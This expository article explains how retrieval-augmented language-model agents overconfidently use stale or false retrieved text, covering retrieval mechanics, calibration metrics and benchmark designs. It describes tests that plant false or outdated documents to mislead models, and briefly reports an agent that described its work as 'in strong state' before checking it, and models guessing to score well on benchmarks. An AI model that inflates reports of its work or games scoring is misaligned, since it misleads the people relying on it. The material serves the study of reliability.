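# Overconfidence of language-model agents in retrieved text they cannot verify

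## What does a language model do with the text it retrieves?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing leaves it with a good deal of knowledge, called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that uses only this knowledge answers "closed-book". Parametric knowledge stops growing when training ends, so it lacks recent news, and it does not include a company's private files. Engineers therefore often connect the model to a search system that finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), calls it the default way to give a model knowledge that it did not learn in training.

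Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) corrects some errors and introduces others. The retrieved text may be wrong or years out of date, and the model often cannot tell. Overconfidence in retrieved text is the tendency to answer from it, or act on it, with more certainty than the text justifies. An old page that someone forgot to delete can cause this, even if nobody has planted a false document.

### From document to prompt

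Before anyone asks a question, software splits documents into passages, which engineers call chunks, because most documents are too long to search or give to the model whole. A passage is typically between 100 and 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, with some overlap between passages, so a cut can fall in the middle of a thought.

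Next, an embedding model, a neural network trained for search, turns each passage into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding model usually processes each passage without the rest of the document.

When a query arrives, the system turns that into a vector too. It then compares the query's vector *q* with the vector *d* of each passage. The usual measure, and the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is cosine similarity. With *q*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ for the numbers in position *j* of the two lists, it is

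$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_j q_j d_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few, often five or ten. Many systems add refinements, such as a keyword search or a second model (a reranker) that reorders the shortlist.

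Software then pastes the surviving passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives. More elaborate methods exist, but Tang and colleagues describe pasting as the default. A typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, includes instructions to "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context" and to say so when the context is insufficient. It has fields for a source and a page number above each passage, but none for a date.

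The instructions, retrieved passages and question form a single text. The model continues it one token at a time, as it would any other text, until the answer is complete. No separate step checks whether the passages are true.

### A returns policy in two versions

Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, but its document store still holds the old policy alongside the new one. The two passages are identical except for that number. A customer who received a jacket 20 days ago asks whether she can still return it. The search system gives the old passage a similarity score of, say, 0.83 and the new one 0.82, so the old passage ranks first and the model tells her that she can.

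This pipeline is working as designed. The formula measures the angle between two vectors and doesn't account for whether a passage is true or when it was written. Both passages concern returns at this shop, so they match the question about equally well, and small, incidental differences determine their order.

The vectors barely capture the difference between 30 and 14, even though these are different words. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two candidate answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The average was 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers, the kind in the shop's policy. Those questions at least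 contained a number for the answer to satisfy, whereas the customer's question contains nothing that favours 14 over 30.

Retrievers built from language models are also poor at telling true statements from similar false ones. In *Fact or Facsimile*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) gave them a factual opening and four continuations, one correct and three with a small error added. The retrievers typically picked the correct one 25–35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The language models they were built from scored 60–70% on the same items, so training for search had largely removed their ability to pick out the correct statement. When Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other questions, the best retriever's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they count as a further weakness. These figures also mean that when the correct statement beat its three near-copies, it beat all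 996 unrelated continuations about four times in five. The retriever was therefore decent at finding text on the right subject, even though it was very poor at identifying which statement was correct.

The score can depend on the answer a passage names as well as on closeness of topic. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. All eight retrievers tested tended to give higher scores to passages with the answer that the retriever itself rated as likely, even where the passage attached that answer to the wrong relation. The study tested general factual knowledge, not shop policies, but 30 days is a common returns period, which may well have raised the old passage's score slightly.

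The closest real measurement of the shop's problem is *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026). Murshed stored every version of facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rides for or who leads a government, then asked for the current value of 468 of them. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Keyword search ranked an outdated version first for 59.2%. The material was not rigged to produce these results. Each question named the same person or body as every stored version of its answer, and the year was in a separate field that the similarity score ignores.

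Engineers can add a date term by hand. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this score:

$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\cos(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,\mathrm{age}/h}$$

By default α is 0.7 and the half-life *h* is 14 days, so a document loses half of its freshness bonus every two weeks. If the shop changed its policy two weeks ago and the old version is two years old, the new passage scores 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.15 = 0.72 and the old one 0.58. If the change is a year old, both bonuses have shrunk to almost nothing, and the old passage ranks first again because of its lead of a hundredth of a point. Somebody has to choose the half-life, and a value that suits news does not suit policies.

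### From answering to acting

The model described so far only answers a question. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a calendar, a code runner or, in a shop, the payment system. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two by control: an agent decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, whereas the designer of a fixed pipeline decides in advance when a search happens.

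*Agentic-R* (2026) describes the loop in which the model writes down the information it has and what is missing, then composes a query. The search system adds passages to the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model judges that it has enough information. For the jacket, an agent might look up the order, find that delivery was 20 days ago, search for the returns policy, read "30 days", conclude that the return is within the limit, and call the refund tool. Each step after the search is sound reasoning, but the 30-day limit is out of date. One more search could have caught the error, but a passage that appears to settle the matter leaves no missing information to list, and so no reason to search again.

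Retrieved text often gives an agent instructions as well as facts. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests customer-service agents that work from an imaginary bank's 698 documents. Some are policies that explain, step by step, which checks to make on a customer and which tool to use for each action. An outdated policy would give the agent an outdated procedure.

Amazon described a similar case in a statement about outages on its retail site. It attributed part of one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Financial Times had linked a run of incidents to AI tools, and that Amazon disputed that account. The company maintains that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the underlying fault lay in systems that let one team's mistake spread too far. Amazon's description of the wiki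 incident is brief, and Amazon is a party to the dispute.

### How a passage can fail

Staleness is one of four ways in which a passage can let a model down.

- A *wrong* passage was never correct. Whoever typed up the new policy wrote 41 days instead of 14.
- A *stale* passage was correct once, and events have overtaken it. This is the 30-day policy.
- An *insufficient* passage is on the right subject but lacks what the question needs. The policy gives the 14 days and leaves out whether they apply to sale items. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has a case in which the question was how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising. The model should have abstained, meaning declined to answer, and it gave an incorrect answer.
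- An *irrelevant* passage concerns something else that happens to share vocabulary with the question, such as the shop's 30-day guarantee on watch batteries.

*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) describes a model that relied on an irrelevant passage. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, it named Yuval Katzenelson, because the search had returned a passage about an Israeli teenager who was "first prize winner" of a competition in 2012. Searches often fail to return the answer even from large collections. Across four standard question sets, Park and Lee found that the top five Wikipedia passages did not contain the answer for 24% to 35% of questions. They searched for the exact wording, so some of those passages may have held the answer in other words.

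### Conflicts, and what "cannot verify" means

A conflict with other information often reveals that a passage is bad. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024) sorts these conflicts into three kinds, and most later work has kept this scheme.

A passage can conflict with a model's stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which has stored Argentina as world champions and is given a correct passage reporting that Spain beat them in the final. In the paper's experiments, the prompt falsely asserts that a country's capital is some other country's capital. These two cases are hard for the model to tell apart.

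Two retrieved passages can also conflict, as the shop's policies would if both reached the prompt. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) entered unambiguous factual questions into Google and had people read up to ten results for each. For about a quarter of the questions, different results led to different answers. They counted any difference between answers, not only contradictions. Some conflicts arise because a passage is out of date. In an example from Park and Lee, OPEC has 14 member countries in a passage from May 2017 and 15 in one from June 2018. An agent's own stored information can also conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose saved memories conflict with their written procedures.

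Finally, a model's stored knowledge can contradict itself, so the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictions in the training data and identifies only two notable earlier studies of the problem. This matters for retrieval because a model with inconsistent knowledge of a fact has little basis for doubting a retrieved passage about it.

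The shop's model may not encounter any conflicting information. The shop's policy was not in its training data, and if the system passes along only the top-ranked result, the model never receives the 14-day version. In one sense of the phrase, a model "cannot verify" a passage when it has no second source to compare it with.

An agent may also have no access to the original document. A web page might carry a notice that the policy changed in spring, but splitting the page into passages can remove both the notice and the date. Sometimes no document would settle which information is current. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes an online retailer whose records disagree on a few points, and the agent can find out which version is current only by asking the client, a simulated operations manager.

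The last sense of "cannot verify" is weaker and probably the most troublesome in practice. An agent may have a browser, a calendar and every opportunity to check, but no sign that it needs to. The 30-day passage is clear and official, and it answers the question. "Cannot" is a stretch here because the agent could check, but the result for the customer and the shop is the same as if it couldn't.

### Two forms of overconfidence

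Overconfidence has a numerical form. Researchers ask a model for its stated confidence, the probability that it is right, and compare this with how often it is in fact right. If it reports 90% across many answers and 60% of them are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points. (Good agreement between the two goes by the name of calibration, which has formulas of its own.)

Agents also show large gaps between confidence and success on tasks that don't test their use of retrieved text. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. All three estimated too high; the true success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini-3-Pro. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. Their overestimates ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much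 smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Both studies used programming tasks, so they show a general tendency toward overconfidence but not what a retrieved passage adds to it.

The other form shows in conduct: the agent acts without a check that the stakes would justify. A check is worth making when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that an error is present and the check would catch it, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Say the jacket cost $80 and there is one chance in ten that the policy passage is stale in a way a second search would reveal. Skipping that search then costs the shop $8 on average, and the search itself costs perhaps a cent. An agent could report "90% sure", be right nine times in ten, and so be perfectly calibrated, and it would still be overconfident in this sense if it issued the refund without looking again.

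The two forms often occur together. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gave agents real AI research problems, records one agent that described its pipeline as being "in strong state" before it had compared the pipeline with the baseline. The pipeline's average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline.

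## How is confident use of wrong or stale text measured?

Researchers need hundreds of answers to measure a model's calibration, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong in about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. To measure the model's behavior, they give it a value they know is wrong and count how often it repeats or acts on that value.

### Comparing confidence with results

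Write *c*ᵢ for the confidence that the model states with answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and *y*ᵢ for the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the *N* answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average confidence in each bin *B*ₘ with the share of right answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

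Bins with more items get more weight, and the best score is 0. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of stated confidence in RAG, uses the standard ten bins.

A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The way confidence is recorded can also distort the score. In *SMARTCAL* (2024), a study of tool use, the software recorded a confidence of zero whenever it failed to find a tool call in the model's reasoning. In one setting, GPT-3.5-turbo also got nearly everything wrong, so the recorded zero confidence matched its near-zero accuracy, and the ECE made it look perfectly calibrated.

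The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, and one at 50% adds 0.25. The score's weakness is that it combines accuracy and calibration in one number. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores a worse 0.24, although its confidence matches its accuracy.

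AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers ranking. It is the probability that a right answer, picked at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})$$

Here *c*⁺ is the model's confidence in a right answer and *c*⁻ its confidence in a wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, with ties usually counting half. The level of confidence doesn't affect the score, so a model that reports 95% on every right answer and 94% on every wrong one scores 1, even if half its answers are wrong. Ties are common in practice. *SMARTCAL* found that a model tended to repeat one fixed figure, such as 80%, whenever it used its search tool.

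Some researchers look only at the errors. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, use the mean confidence on incorrect predictions:

$$\mathrm{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{wrong}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\mathrm{wrong}}}c_i$$

One study compared a small model without tools, the same model with tools, and a version trained to use them. Retrieval changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the study defined *D*_wrong as the questions missed in all three settings. Using the same questions makes the comparison fair, but it keeps only the hardest ones and ignores every error that retrieval fixed.

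### What an average hides

Suppose a shop's model answers customers' questions using retrieved passages, and the passage is stale for 5% of questions. With a current passage, 90% of its answers are right and its average reported confidence is 92%. With a stale passage, 20% are right and its average reported confidence is 90%. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%, and overall confidence is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 90% = 91.9%. The overall gap is therefore only 5.4 points, even though the gap on stale passages is 70 points.

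The other measures follow if the model reports exactly 92% with every current passage and exactly 90% with every stale one.

| Measure | Current passages | Stale passages | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Average confidence | 92% | 90% | 91.9% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 92% | 90% | 91.4% |

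Anyone who sees only the last column would probably approve the system. *NOVA* cites a rule of thumb that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and 0.054 is far below that. But the gap on the stale questions is 70 points. The AUROC even improves when the two groups are mixed, because the slightly lower confidence on stale passages helps rank wrong answers below right ones. Mean confidence when wrong hardly changes, since 95 of the 135 wrong answers come from current passages.

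Evaluations should report results separately for correct, wrong and stale passages. This requires knowing which passages are stale, and nobody has a list of those for a live document store. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests in which researchers chose or wrote the wrong or stale passages themselves.

### Counting what the model does with a bad passage

The reliance rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer or action *â* matches the stale value in front of it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, pair it with the change in accuracy against a run without the stored text:

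$$\mathrm{reliance}=P(\hat a=a_{\mathrm{stale}}),\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{with\ text}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{without\ text}}$$

A model can follow stale notes equally often in two tests but lose very different amounts of accuracy. In one test suite, the model needs a stored note to do the task ("book my usual airline"), so without the note it picks the right option about as often as chance. An 8-billion-parameter model followed the stale note every time and lost 37 percentage points of accuracy. In the other suite, the prompt also contains the current value, and the same model was right every time without the note. When the stale note carried the most misleading cues, such as a newer date, the model again followed it every time and lost 100 points. The loss was larger in the second suite because the model's accuracy without the note was much higher.

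The change in accuracy is also a net figure, so if retrieved passages correct ten answers and make ten other answers wrong, the change is zero.

To isolate the spoiled answers, researchers can count only questions that the model answers correctly with no passage. If *K* is the set of those questions, the rate is

$$\frac{|\{i\in K:\ \text{the answer with the bad passage is wrong}\}|}{|K|}$$

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) calls this ratio the poisoning rate, and *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) calls it the parametric override rate. Unlike reliance, it counts any wrong answer, including "I can't tell". It also leaves out everything the model did not know beforehand. This is a serious omission for private documents such as the shop's returns policy, because the 30-day error would never be counted.

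None of these counts includes confidence, so a study of *confident* misuse needs one measure of each kind.

### How researchers build the tests

The simplest design keeps the question the same and changes the passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had a language model write three passages of similar length for each. One supports the true answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. For a question about the caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021, the true passage names the America First Caucus and the false one names the "Freedom First Caucus". Because the passages match in length and style, a change in the answer must come mainly from the claim. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design to test missing information, pairing a passage with a rewrite that removes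 or blurs only the words that support the answer.

Researchers can test an agent that does its own searching by planting a false document in its search results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated small invented internets with thousands of articles, then had agents answer each question with and without one false article in the first set of search results. The true articles were still available, so an agent could find the answer by comparing sources.

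Tests that use facts that have since changed come closest to ordinary staleness, because nobody has to invent a falsehood. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024, after courts had deferred to federal agencies under it for four decades. Each reversal has an outdated document and an up-to-date one in the same format. When the prompt did not tell the model to trust the document, a Llama model given the outdated version abandoned 30% of its correct answers, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Across four open models and all four subjects, the rate ranged from 17% to 91%, while the models followed the up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.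 GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

An outdated document and its replacement differ in content as well as in age, so Ahmed and colleagues added a control for 50 of the reversals. They kept the old document word for word and changed only the date on which the question is asked. The measure is

$$G=R_{\mathrm{valid}}-R_{\mathrm{superseded}}$$

where *R* is the rate at which the model gives the old answer, first at a date when the document still applied and then at a later one. A model that tracks dates perfectly scores 1. One that repeats whatever it reads scores 0, however good its answers look on current documents.

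Action scoring grades the model's choice of action instead of a written answer. In one of Hu and Ramachandran's scenarios, a stored note puts a meeting in Room A, a calendar entry puts it in Room B, and the result is which room the model books. Software can check the result by exact match, without a second model to interpret an answer. They also rotated the order of the options and averaged the results, to cancel any preference for the first one listed. However, the calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, so the scenario tests which of two visible values the model chooses, not whether an agent would open the calendar.

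All these designs need to control for what the model could already answer without the passage. If an answer is wrong, the passage may have caused the error, or the model may have been unable to answer anyway. A closed-book baseline, which tests the model without the passage, helps separate these cases. If an answer is right, it may have come from the model's training instead of the passage. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model can't have learned them in training. Shah and Ozgur used both methods. They invented the entities, then dropped any question that GPT-5 still answered correctly without searching in at least two of four tries. However, invented facts can't contradict what a model learned in training, so they can't be used to measure how often a passage overrides it.

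The reliability of a closed-book baseline depends on how many times the model tries each question. FutureBench uses one try per question, which takes little compute to repeat but counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guessed right once may well answer incorrectly when given any passage, and the error is then wrongly attributed to what the passage says.

### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

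Search results often mix good and bad passages, and Yigit-Sert varied the proportion. Yigit-Sert first gave two models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with no passages. GPT-4o got 74 right and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Each model then received three passages per question. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic tone, with instructions to subtly contradict the right answer. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

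| Passages supplied | GPT-4o: known answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: known answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two correct, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One correct, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The top row is the surprise. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 known answers to passages that were supposed to be correct, and 42 when all three were false. The falsehoods therefore account for only 14 of the 42 losses. The "clean" passages were the best keyword matches for the question and its answer, each cut to three or four sentences, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. The sample is also small. Llama's apparent improvement from 58.3% to 56.3% in the last two rows is a single question. (Its percentages fit a base of 48 questions, not the reported 49.)

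For confidence, the study used tone. The author labelled each answer 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive, then compared wrong answers across conditions:

$$\mathrm{CI}_c=\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\,\mathrm{wrong},\,c}-\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\,\mathrm{wrong},\,\mathrm{clean}}$$

This "confidence inflation" was 1.61 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama with three false passages, compared with 1.17 and 0.87 with one. These values are large for a scale that stops at 2. They imply that GPT-4o's wrong answers with clean passages averaged below 0.4, which is mostly hedged language, so many of the 28 "lost" answers were probably refusals to commit. With false passages, both models stated errors without hedging, such as 97 billion neurons in the human brain instead of 86 billion. The tone labels distinguish these two kinds of failure, which the override rate counts together. The labels are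 rough because one person assigned them on a three-point scale, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

### When tests reward opposite behaviour

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model stays faithful to the text it receives, even when that text is false. It uses about 1,000 items built from school science questions, each paired with a false passage. For example, if the question is why a tree branch floats and the passage explains at length that wood is magnetic, *FaithEval* scores "wood is magnetic" as correct and "wood is buoyant" as wrong. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but scored 47.5% with the false passages. The paper presents this as a serious shortfall in faithfulness.

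Lai and Huang would credit a model that still answered "buoyancy", because they count only the true answer as correct. *FIDES* (2026) instead rewards following the passage, as FaithEval does. It edits passages for 16,000 trivia questions so that they contradict what models know, and counts any resulting drop in accuracy as a failure to follow the evidence. A model that always follows the supplied text would get both a perfect score on these faithfulness tests and a reliance rate of 100%.

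FaithEval is defensible because its prompt tells the model to use only the information provided. Someone who asks what a contract specifies wants the contract's terms, however odd. But a developer would be wrong to treat a high score as a sign of general reliability. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. On older events, o4-mini adopted Lai and Huang's false answers 33.9% of the time when the prompt let it settle conflicts by its own judgment, and 87.0% of the time when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. Lai and Huang score answers the same way under both prompts, so some of the rise may come from the model following instructions.

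FaithEval's other two parts test behavior closer to what a shop would want. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the other, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89% on the conflict task, while Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged 6%. However, the instruction to report conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% on ordinary passages with no conflict.

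### Groundedness and its blind spot

Companies that run RAG systems often have no list of right answers, so they measure groundedness, also called faithfulness: how much of an answer the retrieved passages support. A second language model usually does the grading. It splits the answer into claims *C* and checks each against the evidence *E*. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the basic formula:

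$$F=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{c\ \text{has support in}\ E\}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. For the customer with the jacket, "You have 30 days to return it" scores 1 because the old policy supports it word for word. If the model adds that the policy may have changed, the score could fall because nothing in the passage supports the warning. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) makes this limit explicit by defining faithfulness as grounding in the evidence, "not factual correctness against the reference". *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports the same limit with Wikipedia articles in which every name had been replaced with a wrong one. Its grounding scores fell but stayed above zero because the models still followed part of the false text.

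A system can also score well for faithfulness without any retrieved text. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), ordinary RAG systems scored about 0.90 for faithfulness, while a system given no passages scored 0.978. The scoring software checked for claims that contradicted the passages, so it found none when there were no passages. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows a related flaw, which is that a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. When that study also required answers to cover the relevant facts, the ranking of models reversed.

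A grader can check whether a cited document is still in force, but an incomplete record can mislead it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using internet technical standards, which replace one another on known dates. Given the texts of both the old and the new standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 answers that cited a replaced one. The researchers then added a line from an incomplete amendment record that listed the old standard as in force. Gemini's count fell from 23 to 1, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. The graders still had both texts but mostly relied on the official-looking line, making the same error they were supposed to catch.

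### Scoring conflicts between passages

Groundedness graders usually pool the passages, so one supporting passage is enough even if another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim against each document separately. For a given claim, let *D*⁺ be the documents that support it and *D*⁻ those that contradict it. Their two scores are

$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{\text{claims with both } D^{+} \text{ and } D^{-} \text{ non-empty}}{\text{all claims}},\qquad \text{CS-R}=\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{|D^{-}|}{|D^{+}|+|D^{-}|}\right)$$

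Lower scores are better on both measures. A claim worded to reflect the disagreement ("most adults should, with some medical exceptions") can count as supported by both sides, so hedging improves the score. In the paper's example, a pooled measure gives a response a perfect 1.0, even though four of its six claims have evidence against them, which makes its CS-C 0.67.

In the detection step, Gemini-3.5-Flash correctly identified whether a claim faced a conflict in 93.5% of 2,293 examples from existing datasets. Of the 50 errors the team examined, 28 came from faulty labels in the datasets, some of them faulty because the recorded answer had gone out of date.

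Three models then wrote short reports on 100 topics from contradictory web pages. About half of the claims involved a conflict, with CS-C scores of 0.51 for GPT-5.4-Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B. Telling the models to hedge barely helped, and the most detailed instructions raised Qwen3's score to 0.56. That may partly be an artefact, because a fair sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" can be split into two one-sided claims that each count against the model.

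The team also fed the detected conflicts back to four models and let them revise their answers to TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy was 1.0 to 4.1 points higher than with plain RAG, but only 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that asked for more careful use of the evidence. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because most of the retrieved pages described chewing as illegal.

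ConflictScore weighs all documents equally, which limits its usefulness for detecting stale text. If both of the shop's policies are in the prompt, "30 days" and "14 days" each get a CS-R of 0.5. If only the old policy is there, "30 days" gets a perfect score of 0.

### Scoring that makes guessing pay

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing when unsure partly because developers tune them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They note that retrieval does not change the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search fails to settle the question.

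Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying through by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points at 0.9.

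Some RAG tests already penalise errors, though mildly. The grading scheme in *RAGtifier* (2025), written for the LiveRAG competition, gives 2 points for a correct and relevant answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an incorrect answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. The scheme scores faithfulness separately, so the stale 30-day answer would get −1 for correctness and full marks for faithfulness.

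A penalty changes behaviour only if the model's confidence drops when the passage is bad. In the invented example, the model reports 90% confidence on stale passages but is right only 20% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, it would answer all of those questions and lose an average of 2.2 points on each.

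## When should a model believe a passage over its own knowledge, and does it?

How far a passage should change a model's answer depends on how sure the model was before reading it and how often the source is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two numbers. Take a question with only two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a 70% chance, which leaves 30% for the other, and then it reads a passage that supports the other. If the source is right with probability *r*, the chance that the passage's answer is true becomes

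$$\frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r+0.7\,(1-r)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the passage's answer is true and the source reports it correctly. The denominator adds the chance that the model is right and the source is wrong. For a source that is right nine times in ten, the result is 79%, so the model should switch. At *r* = 0.7 it is 50%, because the model and the source are equally reliable. At *r* = 0.5 the source is no better than chance, so the probability of the passage's answer stays at 30%.

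A second passage helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Each independent passage multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). Here the odds start at 3 to 7, and a source with *r* = 0.7 multiplies them by 7/3. One passage makes the odds even, or 50%, and a second raises them to 7 to 3, or 70%. If the second passage is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 50%. Copies are common because websites reprint each other, and a shop's old returns policy may remain in a help page, a staff manual and an email template.

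The model in the shop has almost no knowledge of its own to weigh against the policy. If it starts at 50%, the formula gives *r*. To catch a stale passage, it needs evidence that lowers *r* for that specific passage, such as an old date.

### Letting the operator set the trust

Most systems have no setting for *r*. Their designers choose in advance whether the system should follow the passage or the model's own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed choice fails in some cases. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and let π be the share of passages that are right. A system that always follows the passage averages 2π − 1, which is 0.8 when nine passages in ten are right and −0.8 when only one in ten is. A system that ignores passages scores the same whatever π is. The average score of every fixed rule is a straight-line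 function of π, and a system that knows π can do at least as well for every π by switching between rules.

A large disagreement between a model and a passage does not show which is right. AdaCAD, an earlier method, compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the passage, and amplifies the passage's influence more when they differ more. When Pham Van and Tran gave Llama 3.1 8B false information, AdaCAD's average weight was almost the same where the model's own answer was right (0.375) as where it was wrong (0.367). On the false passages where the model knew the answer, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt.

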